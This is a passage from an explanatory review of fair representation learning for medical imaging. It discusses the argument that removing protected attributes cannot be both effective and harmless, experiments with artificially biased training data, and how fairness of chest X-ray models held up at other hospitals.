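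Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that the failures on matching data were predictable. They divide an image into two sets of features. Let X_T be the task features, which the patient's true condition causes, and X_A the attribute features, which the protected attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_T might be the lesion and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin. They call data unbiased if

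P(Y | X_T, X_A) = P(Y | X_T)

so that the attribute features add nothing to the prediction once the task features are known. The paper uses Z for the true condition and R for the representation, but here Z remains the representation.

They then define two properties that removal ought to have. It is effective if ordinary training would have encoded the attribute and removal eliminates it:

I_train(A; Z_ordinary) > I_train(A; Z_fair) = 0

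It is harmless if the fair representation contains as much information about the label in the test data as the whole image does:

I_test(Y; Z_fair) = I_test(Y; X_T, X_A)

The proof has three steps. First, a representation that is independent of the attribute can use only X_T, because X_A reveals the attribute.

Second, a network trained in the ordinary way uses only features that help to predict the label. If the training data are unbiased, X_A is not one of them, so removing it can be effective only if the training data are biased.

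Third, the information in the image splits into two parts:

I(Y; X_T, X_A) = I(Y; X_T) + I(Y; X_A | X_T)

A representation computed from X_T alone can preserve at most the first part. It loses nothing only if the second part is zero, that is, if the test data are unbiased. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once, so removal cannot be both effective and harmless.

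### The assumptions behind the proof

The invented photography studio is a counterexample to the first step. There, the measured lightness L was the task feature and the facial cue F was the attribute feature. Among photographs with L = 6, F determined hair colour, so the data were biased under the definition above. Yet D = L − 2F uses both features, has the same distribution for men and women, and identifies hair colour perfectly. If ordinary training had kept L and F as separate entries, replacing them with D would have removed all information about sex without losing any about hair colour, even on matching photographs.

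Removal cannot beat an ordinary network that already makes the best use of the image, because no representation can contain more information about the label than the image does. On Rule 2, for example, the network was already perfect without removal.

The second step does not fully hold for real networks either. Wang and colleagues' network encoded colour even though colour was unrelated to the class, and Glocker and colleagues could decode race from a network with random weights. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that, if ordinary training picks up useless information, removing it could act as a regulariser and help when data are scarce, but they doubt that this matters for large networks trained on large datasets.

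The proof also covers only the total information about the label, not how errors are distributed. A method could lose some of this information and still make error rates more equal, as Sun and colleagues' chest X-ray system did. The futility result is therefore a reason not to expect better predictions from removal, but it does not apply when the goal is a smaller gap, even with some loss of accuracy.

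### Three ways to bias a dataset

Under this argument, removal could help if the training data are biased and the test data are not. Jones and colleagues tested this on five medical datasets, with 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and created three biased training sets from each by altering half of the positive cases in one group. That group was usually women, non-white patients, patients aged 60 or over, or people with darker skin.

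| Kind of bias | Possible cause | Alteration to half of the positive cases in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Doctors diagnose one group later, so the disease looks different | Make the images less sharp |
| Prevalence | The disease is more common in one group | Delete the images |
| Annotation | Doctors label the groups by different rules | Change the labels to negative |

They trained some networks in the ordinary way, some with LNL, and some with a method that removes the attribute separately within each class. The 660 training runs covered four versions of the data and used five random seeds.

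When the training and test data matched and were unaltered, LNL never clearly improved accuracy in either group, and in some settings it reduced accuracy substantially. When models were trained on biased data and tested on unbiased data, LNL helped the altered group mainly when the bias came from presentation and the attribute was easy to detect in the images, and then by only a few points. With the other two kinds of bias, it helped little or not at all and sometimes reduced accuracy substantially.

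The researchers measured how detectable an attribute was by the AUC of a network trained to predict it from the images. They compared this with the change in accuracy from removing the attribute, averaged over the three kinds of bias. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.600 for the unaltered group and 0.564 for the altered one. The 11 settings form 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.600 means that the more detectable attribute had the better result in 44 pairs and the worse result in 11. For class-conditional removal, the values were 0.673 and 0.600.

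Detectability may not be the reason, though. The six settings with the most detectable attributes all came from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which have hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays. The other five came from much smaller collections of skin and eye images, one with 420 images. If removal worked better in every chest X-ray setting than in every skin or eye setting, and detectability made no difference within either group, tau would still be about 0.55.

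The researchers also used one adversary strength for all datasets, chosen partly so that the adversary could not predict the attribute well. A strength that suits a large X-ray collection might be too high for a small one, which could help explain why the losses were so much larger than in Zong and colleagues' benchmark, where every method was tuned for each dataset. Either way, the poor results on small datasets do not support the idea that removal is a useful regulariser when data are scarce.

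Experiments with deliberately biased data also don't show how well removal would work on naturally biased data. Jones and colleagues point out that researchers rarely know all the biases in a real dataset, and that anyone who had unbiased data could train on that data directly.

The skewed CIFAR-10 test fits their account reasonably well. Colour was extremely easy to detect, but the bias was in prevalence, with each class common in one version and rare in the other. Adversarial removal performed worse than ordinary training, even though the test data were balanced.

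### What carries over to disentangling methods

Jones and colleagues did not train a disentangling autoencoder, but their theoretical argument does not depend on the type of network. It applies to FFVAE, for example, if deleting the entries for sex leaves a code that is independent of sex. In that case, a well-trained ordinary classifier should predict at least as well as one built on this code when the test data match the training data.

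The argument applies less directly to methods that keep much of the information about the attribute. Sex remained highly decodable from Sun and colleagues' disease codes, so their method does not meet the proof's condition of complete independence. FairREAD restores demographic information before making a prediction, which could avoid the loss that the proof describes. Unsupervised disentanglement removes nothing unless someone deletes part of the code or the classifier ignores that part.

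The experiments with adversarial training are harder to apply to disentanglement. An adversary changes the whole representation while the network is learning, whereas an autoencoder also has to reconstruct the image, which may preserve task features that an adversary would destroy. But reconstruction has drawbacks too, as the low accuracy of FFVAE and README on CelebA showed. Zong and colleagues' results for ODR and EnD are more direct evidence about disentanglement, but the two methods performed so differently that neither is representative of disentanglement methods in general.

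### Fairness at new hospitals

The best evidence for removal comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained some of their chest X-ray models with DANN or a class-conditional version of it. On matching data, the rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some networks trained with DANN or GroupDRO closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. The result also held when the researchers measured performance by worst-group AUC.

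This study and the benchmark by Zong and colleagues mainly measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. If a network adds the same amount to every older patient's score, error rates change but each age group's AUC does not. Removing information about age could undo this shift and make error rates more equal without changing the AUC gap that Zong and colleagues used to rank methods.

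Yang and colleagues also searched many trained models for the best compromises, while the benchmark applied one selection rule before comparing methods. Yang and colleagues' result therefore shows that removal can produce a fairer model with little loss of AUC, but not that it usually does. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, DANN did not narrow the gap. Among Yang and colleagues' models for "no finding" and pleural effusion, the fairer ones also had lower average precision and F1 scores, which both measure how well a classifier finds positive cases while limiting false alarms.

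The models were trained on X-rays from Boston, then tested on five other collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam to see whether their fairness held on new data. The hospitals differed greatly; pleural effusion, for example, appeared in 20% of the images from Boston, 39% from California and 6% from Spain.

Models with a higher AUC in Boston tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, models with smaller gaps in Boston almost always had smaller gaps elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For collapsed lung and groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

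A hospital therefore cannot rely on a small gap in the developers' own data. The amount of demographic information in the representation was a better guide, since models that encoded less were often among the fairest on outside images. Jones and colleagues also allow that removing this information can help when a correlation changes between training and use. For example, a network that relies less on age is less affected if the link between age and disease is different at another hospital.

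The evidence on new data is mixed. In Zong and colleagues' tests on new data, LAFTR, another adversarial method, had the worst average rank of 11 methods for the AUC gap. Most of these tests used two of the same X-ray collections. The difference between AUC gaps and gaps in missed diagnoses may explain part of the disagreement. Testing the same models with both measures would show how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

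Yang and colleagues did not test disentangling methods, but Zong and colleagues included two in their eight comparisons on new data. One of these, ODR, ranked better on average than ordinary training on the gap between groups but worse on AUC. Its clearest success was on brain scans from the stronger scanner, where it raised AUC for the worse-off sex from 84.3% to 89.1%. When age was the protected attribute, it lowered AUC for the worse-off group on the same scans from 91.2% to 88.0%. There were fewer than 200 of these scans, so a few patients could account for either change.
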